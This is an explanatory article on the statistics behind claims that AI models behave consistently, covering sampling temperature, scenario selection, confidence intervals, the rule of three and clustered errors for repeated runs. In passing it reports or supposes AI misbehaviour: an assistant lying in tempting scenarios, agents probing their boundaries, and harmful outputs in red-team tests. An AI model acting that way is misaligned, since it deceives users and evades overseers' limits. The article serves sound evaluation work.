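# High consistency percentages in claims about AI behaviour: sample size, self-designed tests and reporting standards

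## What a consistency percentage is made of

A consistency percentage is the share of tests in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaved the same way, or as expected. Such figures appear in company reports, research papers and forum posts, in claims like "the model kept its values in 95% of tests" or "the identity persisted in every session". Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to learn what it can do and sometimes to look for problem behaviour.

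A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the probability of a token as exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary, where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. If the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", with scores of 2 and 1, the answer will be "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of "no". The same prompt can therefore produce "yes" on one run and "no" on another, even with the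 same model and settings.

In theory a temperature of zero makes the output fixed, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, but in practice some variation remains. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and that at 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Much of this variation is in wording and need not affect behaviour, but behaviour varies too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, at temperature zero wherever the model had such a setting. They found that agents (models that act through tools, for example by booking a flight) often failed on a repeat of a task they had already solved. They list rounding in the computer's arithmetic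 and changes in server load among the likely causes.

A consistency percentage is the share of runs that a grader counts as consistent. A *scenario* is one test situation or prompt, and a *run* is one response or conversation that the model produces from it. The *grader* is the person, rule or second model that classifies each run as consistent or not. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses "task" for scenario and "trial" for run, and it runs several trials per task because outputs vary.

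Suppose an author wants to know whether an assistant sticks to the values its developer has stated for it, such as honesty. The author writes 20 scenarios, runs each one once, reads the answers and finds that the assistant kept its stated values in 19. The author reports that the assistant is "95% consistent". The author has been honest, and the arithmetic is right. But a more suspicious author could produce a figure with exactly the same parts by writing 20 scenarios that tempt the assistant to lie, catching it lying in 19 and reporting that it "lies 95% of the time".

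### The choices inside the 95%

A consistency percentage depends first on the population of scenarios its author had in mind, even if only vaguely, such as everyday requests, moral dilemmas or attempts at manipulation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that the items in any benchmark (a standard test for AI models) are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The choice of population can change the result a lot. Suppose an assistant keeps its values in every easy scenario and in half of the hard ones. The same assistant will score 95% on average on a test with 18 easy scenarios and 2 hard ones, and 75% on a test with 10 of each.

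A consistency percentage also depends on how the test scenarios are chosen. The invented author made them up, which is common practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 43.3% contained items handcrafted by the benchmark's creators, while only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set.

Choosing to run each scenario only once also hides whether an assistant always fails in one scenario or occasionally fails in all of them. Suppose one assistant always keeps its values in 19 of the 20 scenarios and always breaks them in the twentieth, while another breaks its values at random 5% of the time in every scenario. In a single pass through the scenarios, the first will score 19 out of 20, which is also the most likely score for the second. Yet a developer could find and repair the first assistant's weakness, whereas the second's failures might turn up anywhere. Rabanser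 and colleagues make the same point about capability: an agent that reliably solves the same 60% of its tasks is much easier to manage than one that solves every task 60% of the time.

The author also tested one version of the model under one group of settings. One setting is temperature, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the temperature that gives the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of ordinary use. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The percentage depends on grading choices too, since a refusal to answer could count as keeping the values, breaking them, or neither.

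The last component is the wording of the result. "In 19 of 20 scenarios that I wrote, the assistant's single answer agreed with its stated values" and "the assistant is 95% consistent" can describe the same count. The shorter version omits the number of scenarios, who wrote them and the fact that each was run only once, and it presents the result as a general property of the assistant. It also doesn't show how far the true rate might be from 95%, and with only 20 runs the difference could be large.

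### Five meanings of "consistent"

The phrase "95% consistent" leaves out what the behaviour was consistent *across*. There are at least five possibilities, and the invented test is relevant to one of them.

| Consistent across | What differs between the answers compared | What 20 scenarios, run once each, reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only the random draw | Nothing, since no scenario ran twice |
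| Rewordings | The phrasing, with the meaning unchanged | Nothing, since each scenario had one wording |
| Scenarios | The situation itself | The assistant passed in 19 of 20 |
| Turns and sessions | The length of the conversation, or a fresh start | Nothing, if each run was one short exchange |
| Model versions | The model behind the product name | Nothing, since the author tested one version |

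Persistence is the better word for sameness over turns, sessions and versions, because the claim there is that a behaviour lasts.

A model can do very well on one row of the table and badly on another. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample on the accept side of the scale, while Claude Opus 5.5, from September, did so for 12%. Of the 22 papers compared between the two versions, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Re-running either version changed the verdict on only one paper. When Guo replaced the system prompt with a single line, all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same, but Opus 4.6's accept share fell to 57%. Opus 5.5 is thus extremely consistent across repeats and this change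 of instructions, but a conference that had set its acceptance threshold with Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 5.5 would still have seen most of its verdicts reverse.

How consistent two versions appear also depends on the measure. When Guo compared the two versions on 57 further papers, they ranked the papers in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points.

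A model version can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the provider may reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Using a name that the provider documents as a fixed snapshot does not fully protect against such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one of its measures halved under such a name while a related measure did not change, and it advises researchers to record the collection date along with the model's name.

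Models can also seem stable when a test only repeats identical queries, even though their scores vary much more when the queries are reworded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that use images of a robot at work to score its progress on an instruction. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 across ten repeats of an identical query, but was 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, nearly six times as large.

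*Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of self-directed agents in public service scenarios, shows that whether a model is consistent under rewording depends on which behaviour is counted. One model probed its boundaries in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run before rewording and in 0.0 to 0.1 after it. But when the study tested two models on four wordings in each of four scenarios, 320 runs in all, each model kept the same broad class of outcome throughout.

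Models can stay consistent when the wording changes. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, expected large models to be inconsistent but found them about as consistent as their human participants, or more so, both across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. They also show why consistency across different scenarios is the hardest kind to interpret. A person can reasonably answer yes to "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and no to the related question "Should euthanasia be legal?", so different answers may reflect good judgement.

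A model can give consistent answers across separate sessions and still change them over the turns of a long conversation. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Ten administrations to the same model, each in a fresh session, gave much the same scores. When six of the models each held a 60-message conversation with a copy of itself before answering, the average scores rose on all four scales.

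Starting a new session is a weak test of persistence. If a system carries no memory between sessions, a new session with the same prompt is just another run, and "the identity persisted in every session" means only that repeated runs gave a consistent identity. Some systems are inconsistent even across repeated runs. *PICon* (2026) put the same basic questions to persona agents (models set up to play a particular person) in a new session with the earlier conversation removed. Mean consistency ranged from 0.92 for one group of agents down to 0.31 for a group called Consistent LLM.

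### What the count measures

The invented author wants to measure a *propensity*, which is how often a model does something under stated conditions, rather than a *capability*, which is whether it can do it at all. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender, so it tends not to produce the best allocation even though it can. One clear success may be enough to show a capability, but a propensity is a rate, so it needs a denominator and a description of the conditions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also caution that a single propensity score shifts with the mix of situations in the test.

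Even a sound consistency rate may measure the wrong thing. High consistency does not establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property named in the claim. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, asked six models to play patients from five published case descriptions and fill in a clinical questionnaire in character. In 30% of the combinations of question and test condition, the model gave exactly the same score in all 50 runs. But the scores were too high. The mildest patient's real score was 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the models' averages for that patient ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. The result shows that the performance is highly repeatable, but it is poor evidence that the models portray these patients faithfully. The invented test has the same weakness. If its scenarios ask the assistant what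 it *would* do, the 19 passes measure what it writes about its values, not how it behaves when given a real task.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology with the research group CSET, applies two questions from laboratory science journal clubs to AI safety evaluations: what was actually measured, and what claims does that support? Her example is the capital of Laos. Naming it unprompted and picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane both tell us something about a person's knowledge of geography, but they are different kinds of evidence. She does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations, since a valid result can still fail to support a broader claim.

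The invented figure is based on 20 responses from one version of one assistant, one to each of 20 prompts. A single author wrote the prompts and graded the responses. This supports the claim that the assistant *can* keep its stated values in a range of situations the author thought worth testing, and that it did so in all but one of them. It also justifies a closer look at the scenario where it failed, which the author could run another fifty times to find out whether the failure was a fluke of sampling or something the assistant does every time.

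## How little a small sample can rule out

The invented assistant kept its stated values in 19 of 20 scenarios, so its observed rate is 95%. Its true rate is the share it would reach over an unlimited number of scenarios of the same kind. With only 20 runs, the observed rate could be far from the true one.

### The binomial model

The simplest model treats each run as the toss of a weighted coin. The assistant keeps its values with the same probability p every time, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. (Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger than this model implies.) The chance of exactly k passes in n runs is then

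C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs pass. For 19 passes in 20 runs there are 20 ways, one for each run that could be the failure. If the true rate is 95%, the chance of scoring exactly 19 is 20 × 0.95^19 × 0.05, or 38%. The same assistant will score a perfect 20 in 36% of such tests, 18 in 19% of them, and 17 or fewer in 8%.

Other true rates can produce a score of 19 out of 20. An assistant with a true rate of 90% scores exactly 19 in 27% of tests, and one with a true rate of 99% does so in 17%. Even an assistant that breaks its values one time in five scores 19 or better about 7% of the time. If 15 developers each tested such an assistant this way, on average one of them could report consistency of 95% or more.

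A confidence interval is the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the score. If a test were repeated many times, a 95% method should give a range that contains the true rate 95% of the time. The actual percentage is the method's *coverage*, and some methods labelled "95%" have coverage far below that.

### The textbook interval

The formula in most introductory courses is the Wald interval, also called the normal approximation. Writing p̂ for the observed rate, it is

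p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

For 19 of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives 0.0487, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0955. The interval therefore runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. The upper limit is impossible, because an assistant cannot keep its values more than 100% of the time.

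Cutting the range off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the lower end too high. The bell curve is symmetric, but chance errors near 100% are not, because a score of 95% has 5 points of room above it and 95 below. The formula also estimates the spread from the score itself, so a lucky score makes the uncertainty look small. In the extreme case of 20 out of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is 1 × 0, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which taken literally would mean that twenty runs had proved the assistant never fails.

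Both faults turn up in real data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, computed intervals for models on a 20-question test in which the model must spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals ran past the possible range, and others shrank to a single point. (The CLT of the title is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

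### Wilson's interval, step by step

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The Wald formula computes the standard error once, at the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each candidate true rate p in turn, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two values of p that only just qualify gives a quadratic equation, whose solution is

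centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

with z = 1.96. For 19 of 20:

1. z² is 3.84, so z²/n is 0.192 and z²/2n is 0.096.
2. The centre is (0.95 + 0.096) / 1.192, or 0.877.
3. Under the root, 0.002375 + 0.002401 makes 0.004776, and its root is 0.0691.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0691 / 1.192, or 0.114.
5. The interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%.

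The lower end is easy to check. If the true rate were 76.4%, the standard error with 20 runs would be 9.5 points. The observed rate of 95.0% is 18.6 points higher, which is 1.96 standard errors.

The interval is centred on 87.7% rather than 95% because the method pulls the score towards one half, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large. In 1998, Agresti and Coull turned this into a shortcut that adds two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures, then applies the Wald formula. The invented test becomes 21 of 24, which gives an interval from 74.3% to 100.7%. This method can also overshoot 100% slightly, so users cut the interval off there.

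### Perfect scores and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial formula directly instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a score that low or lower would have the same probability. For a score of 19 out of 20, the interval is 75.1% to 99.9%.

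If an assistant passes each run with probability p, its chance of passing all n runs is p^n. For a perfect score, setting p^n equal to 0.025 gives the lower end of the 95% interval, which is the nth root of 0.025. For 20 runs, that is 83.2%. The upper end is 100%, because a perfect score cannot rule out an assistant that always passes.

| Perfect score | Lower end of the exact 95% interval | Failure rate at that end |
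|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% | about 1 in 3 |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% | about 1 in 6 |
| 100 of 100 | 96.4% | about 1 in 28 |
| 600 of 600 | 99.4% | about 1 in 163 |

All four authors could truthfully write "100% consistent". But when a forum post reports that an identity persisted in 10 of 10 sessions, that result doesn't rule out an identity that breaks down in 30% of sessions.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. Suppose a test finds no failures in n runs, and let f be the true failure rate. The chance of a clean result is (1 − f)^n. To find the largest f that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and take natural logarithms of both sides:

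n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so n × f ≈ 3 and f ≈ 3/n. The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 15% after 20 runs with no failures, and about 0.5% after 600. These limits are slightly lower than those in the table because the rule is one-sided. It puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit, while the two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end.

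Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the one-sided upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. A model that fails on one such prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

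Clean results are weaker evidence when the failures in question are rarer. An assistant that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of twenty clean runs, compared with 12% for one that fails 10% of the time. Twenty clean runs are therefore about three times as likely from the better assistant, which makes them real evidence for it. The same twenty runs barely distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, because the chances of passing are 90% and 82%.

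Safety tests often run each prompt only a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), one stage of testing drew three responses per prompt, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. But a prompt that makes a model fail half the time will still produce three clean responses one time in eight. The paper warns against treating failure rates from so few samples as failure probabilities.

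### Starting from a prior

Another approach, Bayesian statistics, starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true pass rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior for pass-or-fail data. After k passes in n runs, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act as imaginary passes and failures added to the real ones.

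The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Combining it with a result of 19 out of 20 gives Beta(20, 2), and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 76.2% to 98.8%, very close to Wilson's interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range, which statisticians call a credible interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

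The prior matters most when n is small. Suppose a developer already believes the assistant is very consistent and chooses a Beta(19, 1) prior, which has a mean of 95%. After 10 passes in 10 runs, the developer's credible interval starts at 88%, while a sceptic who began with Beta(1, 1) gets an interval that starts at 72%. The data are the same, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the developer's prior belief. After 600 passes in 600 runs, both intervals start at 99.4%.

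Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), so that the results rather than the analyst's expectations determine the error bars. They also tested this prior where it fits poorly, by simulating models whose true rates clustered around 83%, 50% or 17%. In small samples the credible intervals were too wide, which is a safer error than too narrow when the concern is overclaiming, and they improved quickly as the data grew.

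### Which intervals keep their promise

A simulation can measure coverage because the researcher sets the true rate and can check whether each interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all, and they repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds. They then compared each method's coverage with its stated confidence level.

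Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The bootstrap resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. If all 20 results are passes, every resample is also 20 passes, so the interval has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even in the smallest datasets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They decline to name a sample size above which the Wald formula becomes safe, since that depends on the case and the better methods are just as easy to run.

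The design somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation draws its true rates from the distribution that the method assumes. It also makes the Wald interval look better than it would for true rates near 100%, because the 92.5% is an average over all possible true rates, most of them far from 100%.

The Wald interval often misses the true rate when that rate is close to 100% and the sample is small. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, June 2026) examined programs that sort texts into categories. Their scores are often simple proportions, so the same mathematics applies. The simulations used true rates from 50% to 95% and samples from 10 to 250. When the true rate was 95%, the Wald interval contained it only 66% of the time with a sample of 20, and 40% of the time with a sample of 10.

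Perfect scores explain almost all of the Wald interval's misses. An assistant with a true rate of 95% passes all 10 runs in 60% of tests, and each time the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is therefore wrong in about 60% of tests, rather than the 5% its 95% label implies.

The other methods did much better in Anglin's simulations. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with a sample of 11 and a true rate of 95%. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Clopper-Pearson's was almost always at least 95%, but its intervals were slightly wider. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default for independent texts because it is simple and has high coverage, and considers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable too.

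Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data with 10 to 100 items and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100. This advice is based on simulations with synthetic data and small samples from real benchmarks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, also adopts the Wilson interval and describes its coverage as close to the nominal level with as few as three runs. That slightly overstates the coverage at high rates. If the true rate is 95%, a 95% Wilson interval from three runs contains it 86% of the time.

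These recommendations differ less than they seem to. On the invented test, the four better methods give lower limits within about two points of one another, while the Wald interval's lower limit is about ten points higher.

| Method | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Agresti-Coull | 74.3% to 100.7% | 80.6% to 102.7% |
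| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

### Why rates near 100% are the hardest case

A rate near 100% is a claim about rare failures, and a small test contains very few of them. The invented author's 95% rests on one failure in 20 runs. If a second reader decides that this run was acceptable, the score rises to 100%. If the second reader finds fault with one of the passes, the score falls to 90%, the observed failure rate doubles, and the lower end of the Wilson interval drops to 70%. One relabelled run would also move a score of 10 out of 20 by five points, but nobody would describe the assistant differently because it had failed 11 times instead of 10.

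Larger tests have the same problem when failures are rare enough. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early version of its assistant, reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, a success rate of 98.8%. Kaur computes the exact confidence interval for the failure rate as 0.33% to 3.09%, so the model might fail on one such prompt in 300 or one in 32.

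*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, illustrates how much grading can matter. Human raters checked 360 safety cases and found 13 failures. They agreed on 99.72% of the ratings, disagreeing on one case. That is excellent agreement, but one case is still a noticeable share of 13. For Claude, the raters counted 3 failures in 90 cases, so changing one label would move the failure rate from 3.3% to either 2.2% or 4.4%. Even without any grading error, the exact confidence interval around the 3.3% runs from 0.69% to 9.43%.

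### When a small test is all one can afford

Many authors have to use small tests because a scenario may need an expert to write it, hours of conversation to run it and a careful human to grade it. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce, and note that specialised tests of advanced models often have only tens or hundreds of items per task. A rule against publishing percentages from fewer than several hundred runs would suppress a lot of useful evidence.

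A small test is usable if the author reports the interval and limits the claim to what it supports. How small is too small depends on the claim. The suspicious author from earlier, who caught the assistant lying in 19 of 20 scenarios designed to tempt it, has an interval that starts at about 76%. This is ample support for "the assistant usually lies in scenarios like these", and a few hundred more runs would hardly change how worried anyone should be. The honest author has the same interval but a harder claim to defend. The data support "the assistant keeps its values in at least three-quarters of scenarios like these" but not "the assistant reliably keeps its values", because a failure rate of one in five is still inside the interval. A single clear failure refutes the claim that the assistant never fails, however small the test.

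In *PresenceBench*, models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one type of instruction and 1 in 72 without it. The paper reports a difference of 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to +15.7, and notes that the interval includes zero. Reporting only that failures were six times as common would have hidden this uncertainty. The paper does not claim that the instructions reduce safety, and treats the difference as a hypothesis for later work.

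*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, tested its evaluation tool on 20 components that the tool should have left alone, and it raised no false alarms. The paper computes a one-sided upper limit of 13.9% for the false alarm rate. Because this is below the 20% tolerance it had fixed in advance, the paper concludes that the rate is acceptably low for components of this kind. It explicitly does not conclude that the tool never raises false alarms.

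Some tests are too small even for an interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based loosely on the simulations. For an author with ten runs, the most useful thing to publish may be the transcripts. An author with at least 15 runs can calculate an interval without collecting more data, since it needs only the number of passes and the number of runs. An author who wants to make a stronger claim has to plan for more runs before the test begins.

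## Why repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence

The easiest way to collect more runs is to send the same prompts again. Suppose the invented author runs each of the 20 scenarios ten times, and the assistant keeps its stated values in 190 of the 200 runs. The score is still 95%, but the textbook margin of error falls from about ±10 points to ±3, and the Wilson interval narrows from 76.4–99.1% to 91.0–97.3%. The narrower interval excludes a failure rate of one in ten, but it is valid only if the 200 runs are independent.

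Both calculations assume 200 independent draws from the population of scenarios. The author drew 20 scenarios and looked at each of them ten times.

Running a single prompt 1,000 times and counting 950 passes gives that prompt's pass rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But those runs don't show how the assistant would do on a different prompt, which it might pass every time or never.

Treating repeated runs of one scenario as separate evidence is *pseudoreplication*. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) credit Hurlbert with formalising this error, and they use the scenario as the unit of analysis in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values. Repeats help check whether a failure in one scenario was a fluke, but using the number of repeats as the sample size for a claim about scenarios in general is misleading.

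### The design effect

How much a repeat is worth depends on how alike runs of the same scenario are. Suppose each scenario has its own long-run pass rate, x. Results then vary for two reasons: scenarios have different pass rates, and the model's answers to any one scenario vary from run to run. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

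ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + average variance within a scenario)

If ρ is 0, every scenario has the same pass rate, so a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. If ρ is 1, each scenario always passes or always fails, so repeating it adds no information.

Now take N scenarios with m runs each, and let V be the total variance of a single run. Averaging a scenario's m runs divides the within-scenario part of the variance by m but leaves the between-scenario part as it was. The variance of the overall score is therefore

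(V/N) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = (V/Nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The term V/Nm is the variance that Nm independent runs would give. Its multiplier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, which comes from Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

With ten runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 200 runs have an effective sample size of 200/8.2, or about 24. The margin of error grows by a factor of √8.2, from ±3.0 points to ±8.6. The 180 repeat runs add about as much information as four more scenarios run once each.

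The 0.8 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin around 95% | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | ±3.0 | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | ±4.2 | 89.0% to 97.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 43 | ±6.5 | 84.1% to 98.6% |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 24 | ±8.6 | 78.8% to 99.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | ±9.6 | 76.4% to 99.1% |

At a ρ of 0.1, the repeats are well worth having because they raise the effective sample size from 20 to 105. The pattern of failures indicates which row applies. The estimate of ρ is 1 if all ten failures came from one scenario, 0.80 if one scenario failed nine times and another failed once, and about zero if ten scenarios failed once each. Readers can work this out if a paper publishes the count for each scenario, but not if it reports only "190 of 200".

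However many times N scenarios are repeated, the effective sample size cannot exceed N/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For 20 scenarios and a ρ of 0.8, the limit is 25. Ten runs of each scenario already give an effective sample size of about 24, and a million runs of each would raise it only to about 25. Running 200 different scenarios once each would give an effective sample size of 200 for the same 200 runs, although it would require writing 180 more scenarios.

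A model that is very consistent across repeats tends to have a high ρ, so its repeats are the least informative about new scenarios. In Guo's study of AI reviewers, re-running a model almost never changed its verdict, so ten reviews of each paper would have shown little more than one review about how those models treat papers in general.

### Clustered standard errors

An author rarely knows ρ in advance and has to estimate the uncertainty from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method for this from the social sciences to language model testing. A *cluster* is a group of related results, such as ten runs of one scenario or several questions about one passage of text. The clustered standard error is

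SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of runs, s_ic is the score of run i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum takes every pair of runs within a cluster and multiplies their distances from the average. When two runs of a scenario land on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the standard error grows. When runs of the same scenario have nothing to do with one another, the positive and negative products roughly cancel.

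In the version of the invented test where one scenario failed nine times and another once, a pass scores 1, which is 0.05 above the average, and a failure scores 0, which is 0.95 below it. Two failures in the same scenario contribute 0.9025 to the sum, and two passes contribute 0.0025. The total is 67.5, of which 64.1 comes from the scenario with nine failures. Dividing the total by 200² gives 0.00169. Adding the square of the ordinary standard error, 0.00024, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.044 and a margin of ±8.6 points.

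For repeated runs, Miller recommends the simpler method of averaging the runs of each scenario and then computing an ordinary standard error from the averages. For the same data, the 20 averages give a margin of ±8.8 points.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability tests.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
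| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The correction is large for DROP and minor for RACE-H. MGSM is the closest to the invented test because it has ten versions of each problem. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28. Exact repeats are presumably more alike than translations, but this figure is a reason not to treat 0.8 as typical.

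Miller also calculated how quickly the benefit of repeats shrinks. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes ρ one-third, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, six by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from Žatuchin, in whose model using 20 repeats instead of one raised a coefficient of generalisability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

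Lowering the temperature does not make repeated runs more independent. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero means the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ, the correlation between runs of the same question, rises to 1. Ten runs at temperature zero may agree perfectly, but they provide little more evidence than one run.

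The author also has to choose the right cluster. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the author drew independently. If an author writes four versions of each of five ideas, the test has 20 prompts but only five clusters. The 320 runs in *Read and Ignore*, the study of agents in public service, came from rewordings of only four scenarios, so they support conclusions about those four much better than conclusions about public service in general.

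### When there are few scenarios

Clustered standard errors work well only when there are many clusters. In the worked example, one scenario out of 20 accounted for 95% of the correction. If such scenarios make up 5% of the population, 36% of random sets of 20 will contain none of them. The test would then produce a score near 100% with a tiny margin of error, and the formula could not correct for the problem because those failures would be missing from the data.

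If all 200 runs pass, the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero. An exact confidence interval does not solve this, because the author still has to decide whether to count runs or scenarios. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a lower limit of 98.2%, while counting only the 20 scenarios gives 83.2%. Without evidence about ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the lower figure is safer to publish.

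Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered formula by simulation. Each simulated model had an overall success rate, and its rate on each cluster varied around it, often by a lot. In small datasets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered bell-curve intervals contained the true overall rate as often as they should. Wilson intervals also fell short because they too assume independent questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. As before, the design of the simulation favoured the Bayesian method. Didenko and colleagues put the usual minimum for clustered errors at about 50 clusters, well above the invented author's 20.

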